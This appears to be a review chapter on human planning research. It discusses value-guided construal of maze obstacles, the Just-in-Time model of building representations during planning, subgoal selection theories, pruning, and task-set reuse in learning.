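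A planner could also notice relevant obstacles without choosing a construal. Suppose someone keeps the whole maze in mind and explores the most promising routes first. In the three-obstacle maze, this person would probably run into A and B but never reach C, so their awareness would match the construal model's predictions. Ho and colleagues simulated two search methods of this kind and used the number of times each method ran into an obstacle to predict awareness of that obstacle.

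They compared these with eight other predictors. Most were distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the start, the goal or the path. One was the distance to bottlenecks, places that connect separate regions of the maze and might serve as subgoals. Another was how much an obstacle overlapped with the route people would take if there were no obstacles.

For this comparison, the researchers used a version of value-guided construal in which the planner can revise the construal at each step and is penalized only for adding obstacles. In this version, an obstacle that matters for a few moves receives less attention than one that matters for many. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. The table shows how much each removal raised the model's AIC, a score for comparing models that rises when the fit gets worse. Figures are comparable only within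 a row.

| Measure | Rise in AIC without construal | Largest rise without another predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance to the path taken) |
| Awareness after two steps, first mazes | 204 | 244 (distance to the best paths) |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance to the path taken) |
| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 9 (distance to the centre) |
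| Uncovering an obstacle, first mazes | 292 | 163 (distance to the best paths) |
| Uncovering an obstacle, critical mazes | 181 | 94 (overlap with the route if there were no obstacles) |

Construal was the best or second-best predictor on every measure. In the first set of mazes, though, distance to the path predicted awareness better, by a factor of about two when people had walked the whole route. Relevant obstacles are often near the path, so these mazes don't separate the two explanations well. The critical mazes do, and there construal was by far the best predictor of memory, while removing either search method made almost no difference. The evidence for the theory's most distinctive prediction is therefore strong but narrow, since it comes from four layouts that the researchers designed to test it.

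The experiments support the claim that people choose which obstacles to represent by their relevance to the plan. They are weaker evidence that people "optimally balance" usefulness against complexity, because in most mazes of this kind an obstacle is either necessary or useless. Ho and colleagues also did not vary people's mental capacity, and they list how demands on time and computation affect construals among the questions for future work.

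### When an old simplification persists

A construal that works well in one task may work poorly in the next. In 1945 the psychologist Karl Duncker described a problem in which people receive a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people never think of this because they treat the box only as a container for the tacks, a tendency psychologists call functional fixedness.

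Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, attribute such failures to the effort of representing details and the effort of switching to a different representation. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho gives the example of a building in a pedestrian's way. The pedestrian can represent it as one solid obstacle or as a network of rooms and hallways. The solid version is simpler and usually good enough, since people rarely walk through other people's homes to get to work. But someone used to it may miss a public passage through the building.

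The researchers tested this with mazes made of notched blocks. At first the notches were of little use, so people could treat each block as solid. In later mazes the notches offered shortcuts, but people often kept ignoring them.

In the first study Ho describes, 377 people completed twelve training mazes and then eight test mazes. Their behaviour in the test depended strongly on their training, and the difference between the training conditions narrowed only slightly over the eight mazes. A second study had 294 participants. The model that best explained people's choices included both costs, and the complexity of a representation also helped predict how long people took to respond.

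Ignoring a notch is a different kind of mistake from ignoring an obstacle, because someone who treats every block as solid can still reach the goal by a longer route. A detail like a notch can therefore be useful and still not be worth representing.

Suppose a shortcut through a notch saves 4 points in each maze, representing notches uses 3 points per maze, and switching to the new representation uses 5 points once. Switching then loses 4 points overall for a single maze but gains 3 over eight mazes. A person who expects only one more maze should therefore keep the old representation, while a person who knows that eight are coming should switch immediately. If representing notches and switching used no points, taking the shortcut would always be best.

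Rigidity can be a sensible response to limited mental resources, even when it leads to a worse route in the current maze. But expectations could also produce some of this behaviour. After twelve mazes with useless notches, people might reasonably expect the next notches to be useless too, and not check them even if switching were effortless. The response times suggest that complexity takes mental effort, but they are weaker evidence that switching does. Telling people in advance that the notches had become useful would remove most of the difference in expectations, so any remaining rigidity would be better evidence that switching takes effort.

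### Where the candidate objects come from

The mazes are small, and everything a person needs is usually visible at once. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which infers people's attentional biases from their behaviour, notes that earlier work used simple settings to keep tight experimental control. But in an ordinary room with thirty pieces of furniture, a planner would have more than a billion construals to choose from, even if each piece had only one relevant effect.

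The mazes also come already divided into objects. The obstacles are separate shapes of one colour on a plain grid, and the model counts each as one relation. If it counted every blocked square separately, the penalty for representing a four-square obstacle in full would be 4 points. The best construal of the three-obstacle maze might then include only one square of A and one of B, since one square is enough to block a narrow corridor. The predicted representation would change even though the walls and blocked routes stayed the same.

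A similar problem arose with logical concepts, where adding "one or the other but not both" to the basic operations changed which concepts had short descriptions. In the maze experiments, people answered questions about whole obstacles, so we can't tell from their answers whether they represented only parts of an obstacle. Castanheira and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their data and suggest that eye movements might help.

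Value-guided construal explains how people select from concepts they already have, but not how they acquire them. Everyone who fails Duncker's candle problem accepts afterwards that a box can support a candle, so the theory can describe their mistake as leaving out a relation they knew. That description would not fit someone who had never learned that boxes can bear weight, because they would have no such relation to select.

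The notched mazes have the same limitation, because the researchers decided in advance that people could represent either blocks alone or blocks with notches. Even in Dai and colleagues' alchemy game, people could choose how finely to observe the flasks only from three levels of detail that the game supplied. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that the need to build useful construals also shapes which object concepts people learn. To test this, researchers would have to give people a scene without ready-made objects and see whether different planning tasks lead them to divide it differently.

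## How a simplified task representation is built during planning

Value-guided construal defines the best set of obstacles to represent, but finding it by comparing every possible set takes more effort than planning with all the obstacles. Scoring even one set requires working out how well the resulting plan would do with the omitted obstacles present, so a planner has to consider an obstacle before learning that it is safe to ignore.

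In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues make this objection to theories in which people settle on a representation before they start to simulate. The objection does not undermine the maze results, because Ho and colleagues used the exhaustive search only to set a standard. In an earlier paper, *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, Icard and Goodman also ask which part of a person's causal knowledge best balances accuracy against the computation it requires. An answer to that question describes the representation a good planner should end up with, but not how the planner finds it.

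Chen and colleagues propose that people build the simplified representation while they plan. People might instead avoid the calculation by learning from experience which details tend to matter, but Chen and colleagues argue that such lessons don't transfer easily to new tasks.

### Adding obstacles one at a time

Their Just-in-Time model plans a route through a maze as follows:

1. It starts with only the player, the goal and the central walls, which are the same in every maze.
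2. It searches for a route to the goal as if there were no other obstacles.
3. It follows this route in simulation, and before each move it checks the next square against the visible maze.
4. If an obstacle occupies that square, it adds the obstacle to the representation and searches for a new route from where it is.
5. As it goes, it may forget obstacles, especially those that have gone unused for longest.

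The search in steps 2 and 4 is partly random. The probability of exploring a square next is proportional to

exp[−(α_d d + α_h h)]

where d is the square's distance from the start, h is its distance from the goal if nothing were in the way, and the two weights α_d and α_h set how much each distance matters. The model can therefore try different routes on different runs through the same maze.

This procedure avoids the circularity because it never scores a construal. The planner searches again only after it discovers at least one new obstacle, so if it forgets nothing, it needs at most eight searches in a maze with seven obstacles. If the search always found the shortest route, the final plan would also be the best one, because ignoring obstacles can only add routes.

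Eight searches are still more than the one needed by someone who represents everything from the start. The procedure mainly saves memory, and whether it also saves computation depends on the maze.

### The order of the search

In the three-obstacle maze from the preceding section, obstacle A blocks the straight corridor, B blocks the longer upper corridor, and the lower corridor is the longest but open. C stands in a dead end. Suppose that A and B are at the entrances to their corridors, so the simulated player never has to walk back, and that the player forgets nothing. The order in which the player tries the corridors then determines which obstacles are included in the construal.

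| Corridors tried, in order | Obstacles represented | Score after subtracting the number of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | None | −11.4 |
| Straight, lower | A | −12.4 |
| Upper, lower | B | −12.4 |
| Straight, upper, lower | A and B | −13.4 |
| Upper, straight, lower | A and B | −13.4 |

Whether a player represents B depends on the order in which they try the corridors. They always represent it if they try the upper corridor first, and never if they try the lower one first. If they start with the straight corridor, it depends on which one they try next. If a player tries the straight corridor first 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, and then picks the shorter remaining corridor 80 per cent of the time, the probability of being represented is 0.88 for A, 0.74 for B and zero for C. Value-guided construal gives a probability of nearly 1 for both A and B.

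Three of the five orders score better than −13.4, the highest value any construal could reach in the preceding section. This is possible because value-guided construal assumes that people follow the plan that looks best in their construal, so someone who represents no obstacles would walk straight into A. The Just-in-Time player can instead keep to the lower corridor after finding it clear, without checking whether another looks shorter. But if the straight corridor had been open, a player who happened to try the lower one first would have taken 12 steps instead of 6.

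Chen and colleagues compared four procedures on 40 randomly generated mazes. They scored each procedure on the length of its route, the number of squares it explored during the search and the number of obstacles it represented, and they varied the weights on the last two. The Just-in-Time model did best under most combinations of weights. Representing every obstacle did best when search had a large weight and representation a small one, as we would expect if repeated planning is the Just-in-Time model's main computational burden. Value-guided construal did best only when search had no weight and representation had little.

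The Just-in-Time model also represented fewer obstacles on average than value-guided construal, and in one maze fewer than half as many. Part of that gap arises because value-guided construal assumes that a player blocked by an ignored obstacle stays stuck, whereas a real person would walk around it.

### Mazes again

The Just-in-Time model predicted all nine of Ho and colleagues' measures of awareness, memory and attention better than value-guided construal did. The differences were largest in the experiments where people used a mouse to uncover hidden obstacles. The correlation between predicted and actual uncovering was 0.88 for the first set of mazes and 0.95 for the critical mazes, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

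This comparison favours the new model, however. Value-guided construal calculates which obstacles matter from the complete maze, but people in these experiments could not see the whole maze and had to discover the obstacles bit by bit, much as the Just-in-Time model does. The recall experiment is a fairer test because people saw the whole maze while planning. In that experiment, the two models performed almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Their predictions also correlated at 0.95 with each other, so the experiment could hardly distinguish between them.

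Chen and colleagues also fitted the search weights separately for each measure. For six of the nine measures, the best-fitting weight on distance from the goal was negative. By the formula above, a negative weight makes the search favour squares further from the goal, which is odd for someone trying to reach it. The good fits therefore support the general idea of adding obstacles along simulated routes more than they support this particular search.

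### Predicting where a ball will land

The two models' predictions differ more clearly for objects that change the course of events but not the outcome. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a task in which a ball drops through an array of fixed obstacles and people predict where it will land. The model simulates the fall, with some randomness in the ball's starting position and bounces, and adds an obstacle to its representation when the ball comes within a small distance of it.

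In the first experiment, 220 people made predictions. On a third of the trials, they then saw one obstacle in two slightly different positions and judged which was the original. The Just-in-Time model's predictions correlated at 0.87 with recall, compared with 0.82 for value-guided construal. The two models' predictions were again highly correlated with each other (0.93). The best-fitting rate of forgetting was zero, so these data don't support the Just-in-Time model's forgetting step.

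The follow-up, with 50 people, used obstacles for which the models make opposite predictions. The floor now had five buckets, and people chose the one where they thought the ball would land. For example, the ball might be certain to hit an obstacle above a funnel that leads to the third bucket. The obstacle changes the ball's path, but the ball lands in the third bucket with or without it. Value-guided construal leaves the obstacle out because it doesn't change the answer, but the Just-in-Time model includes it because every simulated ball hits it.

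An obstacle might instead sit at the edge of the ball's likely path. The ball misses it half the time and lands in the third bucket, but otherwise bounces off it into the fifth. Someone who ignored this obstacle would give the third bucket a probability of 100 per cent instead of 50, so value-guided construal includes it. The Just-in-Time model includes it in only about half of its simulations, so it predicts worse memory for this obstacle than for the one above the funnel.

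People remembered obstacles like the one above the funnel better. Recall correlated at 0.84 with the Just-in-Time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. The result is convincing because the researchers kept the model settings from the first experiment, and because the two models predicted effects in opposite directions.

Two control experiments, each with 100 people, make it less likely that people simply remember whatever they look at while following the ball's path. In one, the ball bounced off obstacles of one colour and passed through those of another. People remembered the solid ones better, mainly when the ball reached them early in its fall. In the other, a pair of teleporters moved the ball to a different part of the scene. Swapping the entrance and exit changed which obstacles the ball hit but left the scene looking almost the same. People remembered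 the obstacles that the ball hit, but did no better than chance on the others.

The follow-up tested prediction rather than planning, so it doesn't show that people leave B out of their representation of a maze when they happen to try an open corridor first. A maze with two equally attractive routes, one of them blocked near its end, could test this. People who tried the open route first should remember the obstacle on the other route poorly.

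The Just-in-Time model also depends on the scene staying still and in view, and on obstacles affecting only what comes close to them, as is the case in both tasks. In a familiar town, people may recall useful landmarks before they simulate anything, which the model doesn't cover. The model also adds objects to the representation only when they get in the way. Someone who had learned to treat notched blocks as solid would never plan a route through a notch, so this procedure would not lead them to discover the shortcut.

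### Attention spreads to nearby obstacles

Search order doesn't account for everything people notice. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (July 2026), Castanheira and colleagues tested whether awareness of an obstacle also depends on what surrounds it. They reanalysed two of the earlier maze experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people had six seconds to study each maze before the obstacles disappeared.

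Attention seems to spill over from relevant obstacles to irrelevant ones nearby. For each obstacle, the researchers ranked the others by distance and used people's awareness of them to predict awareness of that obstacle. In the first dataset, awareness rose by 0.26 points for each additional point of awareness of the nearest obstacle and by 0.29 for the second nearest. It fell by 0.13 for each additional point of awareness of either of the two furthest. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for value-guided construal's predictions, so relevant obstacles being close together doesn't fully explain it.

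A reviewer of Castanheira and colleagues' paper suggested that attention might instead spread along the path people trace through the maze. The researchers replied that people also represent relevant obstacles far from the path, which is a good argument against the idea that people trace only the final path. But under the Just-in-Time model, people also trace routes they later abandon, and neighbouring obstacles would often lie along the same abandoned route. The data therefore don't fully distinguish spillover from route-tracing.

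The layout of the maze matters in another way. Castanheira and colleagues measured how far the relevant obstacles were concentrated on one side of view:

(relevance on the left − relevance on the right) / (total relevance)

Each obstacle's relevance is the probability that value-guided construal gives it. If these probabilities add up to 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the index is 1/3. The index is zero when the two sides have equal totals and further from zero when one side dominates.

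People's awareness came closer to the optimal construal when the relevant obstacles were more concentrated in the left or right half of the maze. The effect was small but appeared in all three datasets. People also solved the more one-sided mazes faster and took more direct routes. In the new experiment, eye-tracking confirmed that people mostly kept looking at the centre, so eye movements can't explain the effect in that experiment. Concentrating the relevant obstacles in the upper or lower half had no consistent effect. Castanheira and colleagues suggest that the left-right split matters because points on opposite sides of the vertical midline can be close together in view but far apart in the visual cortex, which may make it easier to suppress distractions from the other side.

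### Differences between people

Some people showed strong spillover and others almost none. People with more spillover also tended to have sparser representations, meaning they reported high awareness of some obstacles and low awareness of the rest. Measurement may explain part of this link, because if someone rates every obstacle nearly the same, there is little variation for the ratings of neighbouring obstacles to predict. People also differed in how strongly they favoured one side of the maze. The strength of this preference in mazes whose relevant obstacles were on one side correlated at 0.88 with its strength in mazes where they were not, so some people seem to concentrate on one side even without a reason in the maze's layout.

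To include spillover, Castanheira and colleagues adjusted the probability that value-guided construal gives each obstacle, Pᵢ, by averaging it with its neighbours:

Pᵢ(new) = ½ [Pᵢ + the mean P of obstacles within three squares]

Suppose a relevant obstacle with a probability of 1 and an irrelevant obstacle with a probability of 0 are each other's only neighbours. The revised model gives both a probability of 0.5, so it predicts that people will notice the irrelevant obstacle more, and the relevant one less, than the original model predicts.

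The revised model fitted awareness better than the original in all three datasets. But in the new experiment, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides, and the revised model did slightly worse than the original when they were on one side. Adjusting the three-square distance for each person improved the fit further, but the researchers urge caution because there were few trials per person.

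The revised model still starts from value-guided construal's exhaustive calculation, so it doesn't solve the circularity problem. Its creators don't think people plausibly perform that calculation. They suggest that attention might first narrow the range of obstacles, and that people then add obstacles from this range to their mental representation as they simulate routes.

### Features that don't help the plan

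These results weaken the claim that people's construals optimally balance usefulness against complexity. People remember an obstacle above a funnel because their simulation ran into it, although it doesn't affect their answer. They notice an irrelevant obstacle more when it stands beside a relevant one. Neither detail helps with the task, and leaving it out would simplify the representation. On one measure, speed, people in the new maze experiment did better on trials where their awareness departed further from the optimum.

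Resource rationality could still explain why people represent the obstacle above the funnel. Lieder and Griffiths's formula compares whole procedures, including the resources needed to run them, while value-guided construal counts only the obstacles in the finished representation. To find out that the obstacle makes no difference, a person has to simulate the ball's fall with it, and by then they have already represented it. A good procedure can therefore leave some useless details in the representation. Like adjustable costs, this explanation could be made to fit almost any result, but Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying their procedure in advance and testing which details it leaves in.

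Spillover is harder to defend in this way, since noticing an irrelevant neighbour doesn't seem necessary for finding a route. Castanheira and colleagues suggest that people may have learned or evolved to attend to whole regions because obstacles in natural scenes tend to cluster. If so, spillover reflects a structure in natural scenes that these mazes lack. It could also reflect a limit on how precisely people can direct their attention. Training people on mazes where relevant obstacles are always far apart would help distinguish these explanations, because spillover should weaken if it is a learned habit but not if it is a fixed limit.

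## How people divide tasks into subgoals

Someone who knows which obstacles matter still has to find a way past them, and the number of possible routes grows quickly with distance. People often shorten the search by choosing a subgoal, an intermediate point to reach first. In an example from Correa and colleagues, a person going from work to the post office first heads for a familiar café along the way.

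### How a subgoal saves work

Suppose a trip takes six steps, with two choices at each step. A traveller who examines every path has to look at 2⁶ = 64 of them. If the traveller decides in advance to pass through a particular place after three steps, they examine 2³ = 8 paths to find the way there and another 8 from there to the goal, or 16 in total.

The subgoal shortens the search because the traveller ignores the other seven places reachable in three steps. Each of those has eight continuations, so the subgoal rules out 56 complete paths, and the traveller misses the best path if it is among them. If the traveller has to compare all eight halfway points first, the subgoal doesn't shorten the search. It therefore helps only someone who already has reason to think it lies on a good route.

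Subgoals can also make planning possible for someone who would otherwise fail. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes simulated planners that tended to lose their place in long sequences. Those that jumped from subgoal to subgoal could still reach the goal, because they had fewer decisions to keep track of.

### Choosing subgoals by search cost

Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals that keep both the path and the search for it short. The reward for heading from place s to place z is

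R(s,z) = −E[steps in the path + time spent searching]

A traveller with a set of subgoals Z and a goal g can head for any subgoal or go straight to the goal. The best plan has the value

V_Z(s,g) = max over z in Z or z = g of { R(s,z) + V_Z(z,g) }

where V_Z(g,g) = 0. The value of the whole set is an average over the trips that the person expects to make:

V(Z) = Σ p(s,g) V_Z(s,g)

Here p(s,g) is the probability of having to travel from s to g. The formula has no penalty for keeping many subgoals, and the traveller can ignore any of them, so adding one never lowers the value. Correa and colleagues therefore score each place as if it were the only subgoal.

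The search method can change which subgoal is best. Take a trip from station 1 to station 5 on a ring of ten stations, numbered 1 to 10. A random walk moves to a random neighbour until it reaches its target. Breadth-first search spreads out evenly and remembers every station it has checked. Iterative deepening tries all routes of one step, then starts again with all routes of up to two steps, and so on. It repeats a lot of work but only has to remember its current route. The table shows how many stations each method checks on average, counting the start of each search.

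| Search method | Straight to station 5 | Through station 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative deepening | 22 | 14 |
| Breadth-first search | 8.5 | 9 |
| Random walk | 25 | 34 |

Iterative deepening benefits from a halfway subgoal because two short searches avoid the longest rounds. The random walk does worse with one, as it did in Correa and colleagues' grid simulation. A subgoal at a station next to the start or the goal would do it less harm, at 32 checks. Breadth-first search gains nothing from a halfway subgoal on this ring, but it did benefit from one on the grid, where the area to search grows much faster than the distance.

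Iterative deepening may be the most realistic of the three for people. It needs little memory, and it resembles a strategy that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot proposed from his studies of chess players.

### Bottlenecks, short codes and hidden clusters

Other theories derive subgoals from the map itself. Many environments have bottlenecks, such as doorways, that connect one region to another. One way to find them is to measure each place's betweenness, which is the share of shortest paths that pass through it, averaged over all starts and goals.

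*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) argues that the best subgoals give the shortest description of the solutions to all the tasks a person faces. Suppose crossing a room takes three steps, with two choices at each. Describing each trip takes 3 bits, so ten trips take 30. The person could instead store the route once as a routine, which takes 3 bits. Each trip then requires only a choice between the two single steps and the routine, which takes about 1.6 bits, so the total for ten trips falls to about 19. Each new routine also adds an option to later choices, which limits how many routines are worth having. Correa and colleagues' formula does not include this limit.

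Badly chosen subgoals can be worse than none. Solway and colleagues simulated learners in an environment with four rooms. A learner with routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest path sooner than one with no routines, but a learner with routines for reaching the corners took longer than either.

People can find bottlenecks without seeing a map. In one experiment, 40 people learned which of ten locations in a town were neighbours, and then chose a site for a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. Although every location had three neighbours, people chose the two at the bottleneck 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjusting for chance. A bus stop there would be useful however someone plans, so another experiment gives better evidence about planning. When ten people had to name any one place on the shortest route between two regions, they tended to name the bottleneck.

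Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, suggest that people assume places belong to hidden clusters and infer what those clusters are:

P(clusters | map, trips) ∝ P(map | clusters) P(trips | clusters) P(clusters)

Under the model's assumptions, there are many connections within a cluster and few between clusters, and trips usually start and end in the same cluster. For a longer trip, the planner first works out which clusters to cross and then fills in the steps.

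### A ring on which the theories disagree

The theories mostly agree about obvious bottlenecks, so Tomov and colleagues used a map without any. In their experiment, 87 people learned to navigate a subway whose ten stations formed a ring, like the one above. In training, each person made 20 trips from station 1 to 3, 20 from 4 to 6, 20 from 10 to 7, and 20 random trips. They then had to go from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction.

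Betweenness doesn't predict a preference for either direction, because all the stations have the same value. Short codes don't predict one either if all trips are equally likely, as Solway and colleagues assumed in their analyses, although their theory allows for other sets of trips. The cluster model groups the stations as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The route through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups and the route through station 7 crosses two, so the model predicts a preference for station 5. Of the 87 people, 58 went through station 5.

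If people choose subgoals to reduce searching, the route they should take depends on how many subgoals they have. With iterative deepening, a subgoal on the route saves twice the product of its distances from the start and the goal. Station 8 or 9 therefore saves 4 checks on the trip from 10 to 7, while station 2 or 5 saves only 2 on its own training trip. A traveller with one subgoal should choose 8 or 9 and then go from 6 to 1 through station 7, but most people went the other way. With three subgoals, the best set also includes 2 and 5, and the route through station 5 then takes 18.5 checks rather than 20.5. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people plan with a single subgoal, but not against the idea that they choose subgoals to reduce searching.

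Clusters can also lead people to take a longer route. Tomov and colleagues removed station 10, which made the trip through station 7 one step shorter. After similar training, 53 of 78 people still set off towards station 5, significantly more than in a group that had practised only random trips.

### Comparing the theories on thirty maps

Correa and colleagues tested the theories on a much wider range of maps. They listed all 11,117 different ways to connect eight places into a single network, found 1,676 with enough long trips for their experiment, and drew 30 of these at random. The analysis included 806 people, each of whom made 60 trips on one map. The screen showed the places in random order around a circle and, during a trip, only the connections from the current place, so people couldn't judge distances by eye. Half the trips took only one step, and the researchers chose these to even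 out how often people visited each place.

The researchers then asked about subgoals in three ways. For each of ten trips, people chose a place they would visit along the way and, separately, a subgoal, or the goal itself if they would not use one. Finally, they chose one place for instant teleportation. The first two measures correlated at 0.98, but the teleportation answers correlated at only 0.58 with either. The answers were modestly related to behaviour. When several routes were equally short, the routes people had chosen earlier were consistent with the subgoals they named 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent expected by chance.

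The table shows how much each theory improved on random guessing. Higher figures mean a better fit, but they can be compared only within a column.

| Predictor | Chosen as a subgoal | Visited along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Search cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Short codes | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
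| Hidden clusters | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Number of earlier visits | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |
| Search cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Search cost with iterative deepening did better on every measure than the theories based on short codes and hidden clusters. But those theories predict regions, so the researchers had to decide how to turn regions into individual subgoals. This may have put the two theories at a disadvantage on maps without clear regions.

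The best predictor, betweenness, does not include the amount of computation that search requires. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use it as an approximation, because its subgoals were similar to those from iterative deepening across the 11,117 maps. However, calculating betweenness exactly requires finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places, which is far more work than planning one trip.

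People may instead pick up the preference from practice. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained neural networks to produce shortest paths on the same 30 maps. When several paths were equally short, the networks tended to choose ones through places with high betweenness, even for trips they had not seen in training. Networks trained to produce random paths did not develop this preference. The effect was small, but it shows that experience with short routes can produce a preference for these places without any calculation of search effort.

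The map alone doesn't determine which places make good subgoals. Tomov and colleagues changed people's routes by changing only their training trips, and in theory a different search method can also change the best subgoal. The evidence that people's own search methods matter is weaker, because Correa and colleagues could not observe how people searched, and none of these experiments limited people's memory or time to see whether their subgoals changed. Cognitive limits still help explain why people use subgoals at all, since someone who could search the whole map instantly wouldn't need them.

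### Pruning and reusing parts of plans

People also save work by abandoning some paths before reaching the end, which researchers call pruning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 people to plan two to eight moves among six boxes. Each box led to two others, so eight moves allowed 256 sequences. One move gained 140 points, but a few moves lost 70, 100 or 140, depending on the participant's group.

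Suppose a sequence loses 70 points and then gains 140. Its true value is 70. If a person stops thinking after the loss with probability γ, its apparent value is

−70 + (1 − γ) × 140

When γ is above one-half, the sequence looks worse than gaining nothing. Huys and colleagues estimated γ separately for large losses and for other moves, and found that it was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 people. People also weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but the evidence of pruning remained after allowing for this.

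In the group with losses of 140, pruning did no harm because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. In the other groups, pruning reduced people's earnings, yet they seemed to prune just as much. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex. A reflex can still save effort on average, but a fully resource-rational planner would have adjusted its pruning to the task.

People chose differently when they had to plan more moves. In the group with losses of 70, people accepted a large loss to reach the large gain when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss. The payoffs of those three moves were the same, so the change fits an explanation based on cognitive limits. However, it doesn't show that people became more inclined to prune, because a constant chance of stopping the search at each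 move can produce the same pattern.

Pruning unlikely outcomes is easier to justify, because they usually contribute little to an average. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that players steering a spaceship between planets tended to ignore such outcomes. The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* describes a study in which human planning was closer to an optimal balance of reward and computation than to combinations of known shortcuts.

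In a later version of the box task, people planned three to five moves without being told how. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, 2015) reports that they pruned, split long sequences into shorter ones and reused earlier solutions. Splitting five moves into three and two cuts the number of sequences to examine from 32 to 12 (8 + 4). Reusing a remembered solution avoids the search altogether.

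Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) found in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* that people developed their own favourite sequences for reaching subgoals. These favourites differed from person to person, which the layout of the task alone can't explain. More likely, people kept using solutions they had already found because looking for a slightly better one would have required another search.

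## How people reuse rules and group situations when learning from reward

People can reuse a solution even when the new situation looks different. In an example from Brown University (2014), a person who switches from an iPhone to an Android phone can guess that a "settings" icon will lead to a brightness slider. Reuse can also go wrong, as when a visitor from a small town greets strangers in New York.

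In psychology, a task-set is a learned group of rules for which action to take in response to each stimulus. For example, two phones are different contexts, but much the same task-set works for both. The task-set is latent, meaning the learner can't observe it and has to infer it from which actions bring rewards.

### Guessing which rules apply

Collins and Frank (2013), in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, model how a learner decides whether to reuse an old task-set in a new context or start a new one. Suppose the learner has met n contexts, and Nᵢ of them share task-set i. Before any feedback, the probabilities for the next context are

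P(old set i) = Nᵢ / (n + α)

P(new set) = α / (n + α)

A higher α makes the learner more likely to start a new task-set. If three contexts share one task-set, a fourth context has another, and α is 1, then a fifth context has a 3/5 probability of using the first set, 1/5 of using the second and 1/5 of starting a new one. Each context counts once, however often it occurs, so a set that someone uses every day in only one place has a count of one.

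Feedback then changes these probabilities by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the learner sees a circle in the new context and has four keys to choose from. Key 1 is correct under the popular set, key 3 is correct under the other old set, and all four keys are equally likely to be correct under a blank new set. If key 1 earns a reward, the popular set's probability rises to 86 per cent. If it doesn't, the popular set is ruled out, and the other old set becomes twice as likely as a new one. The learner can therefore use the result of a single key press to guess the right keys for shapes it hasn't yet seen in this context.

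Like Anderson's model of categorisation, this model keeps only one grouping as it learns and can't revise it later. In simulations, a more exact version learned faster but showed the same general patterns.

### Structure without an immediate benefit

Collins and Frank tested whether people build task-sets when they have no immediate reason to. Participants learned by trial and error which of four keys to press for each coloured shape. The table uses colours and shapes throughout, although the actual features varied between participants.

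| Phase | Colour | Key for a circle | Key for a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Red | 1 | 2 |
| Training | Yellow | 3 | 4 |
| Test | Blue | 1 | 2 |
| Test | Green | 1 | 4 |

In training, a "flat" learner can memorise four associations, one for each coloured shape. A learner who builds task-sets needs six: one from each colour to its set, and two within each set. Building task-sets helps only in the test, where the learner can reuse the red set for blue. The learner has to build a new set for green, because green combines one rule from red with one from yellow. Every test key had already been correct for the same shape in training, so a preference for familiar keys can't explain any difference between blue and green.

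The 33 participants learned the blue rules moderately faster than the green ones. When they made mistakes with green, they also tended to press a key that was right for the same shape in another colour. For example, someone who finds that key 1 works for a green circle may apply the red rules and press 2 for the green square.

People could instead have treated the shape as the context and the colour as the stimulus, and then the blue rules would have no advantage. To find out which structure each person had built, the researchers used switch costs, the extra time people take when the task-set changes between trials. People who slowed down more for a change of colour than for a change of shape tended to show a larger advantage for blue (r = 0.39). The 11 people who slowed down most for colour relative to shape showed the advantage, and the 11 at the other extreme did not. The 11 in between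 also showed it, although their switch costs gave no sign of a task-set. They may have built one that the measure did not detect, or reorganised what they knew during the test.

In a second experiment with 35 people, the researchers measured switch costs during training and then changed whichever feature each person seemed to treat as the context. The advantage for reusable rules appeared again, but the error pattern replicated only partly. The evidence that people build unnecessary task-sets is therefore stronger than the evidence that they apply them too widely.

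People also tended to expect a new situation to need new rules. When Collins and Frank fitted their model to people's choices in the first experiment, α averaged 4.5. With that value, after two training colours with separate task-sets, the model starts with a 69 per cent probability that a new colour needs a new task-set.

### How many strategies people monitor

A person with many task-sets must track which ones might currently apply. Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, estimated how many task-sets people can monitor at once. In their first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits and pressed one of four keys. The best key for each digit earned a reward 90 per cent of the time, and the others 10 per cent. After every 36 to 54 trials, the best keys changed without warning. In one session the rules were always new, while in the other the same three sets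 of rules kept returning.

People recovered from a change faster when old rules returned. Soon after such a change, getting one digit right also made them more likely to get the next one right, even if it was a different digit. This suggests they were retrieving a whole set of rules, because relearning each association separately would not produce this effect.

In the model that fitted best, people monitor a few task-sets and estimate how reliable each is. If one set is probably right, they use it. If none is, they build a trial set from strategies in long-term memory and keep it only if it proves reliable. Sets they stop monitoring stay in long-term memory.

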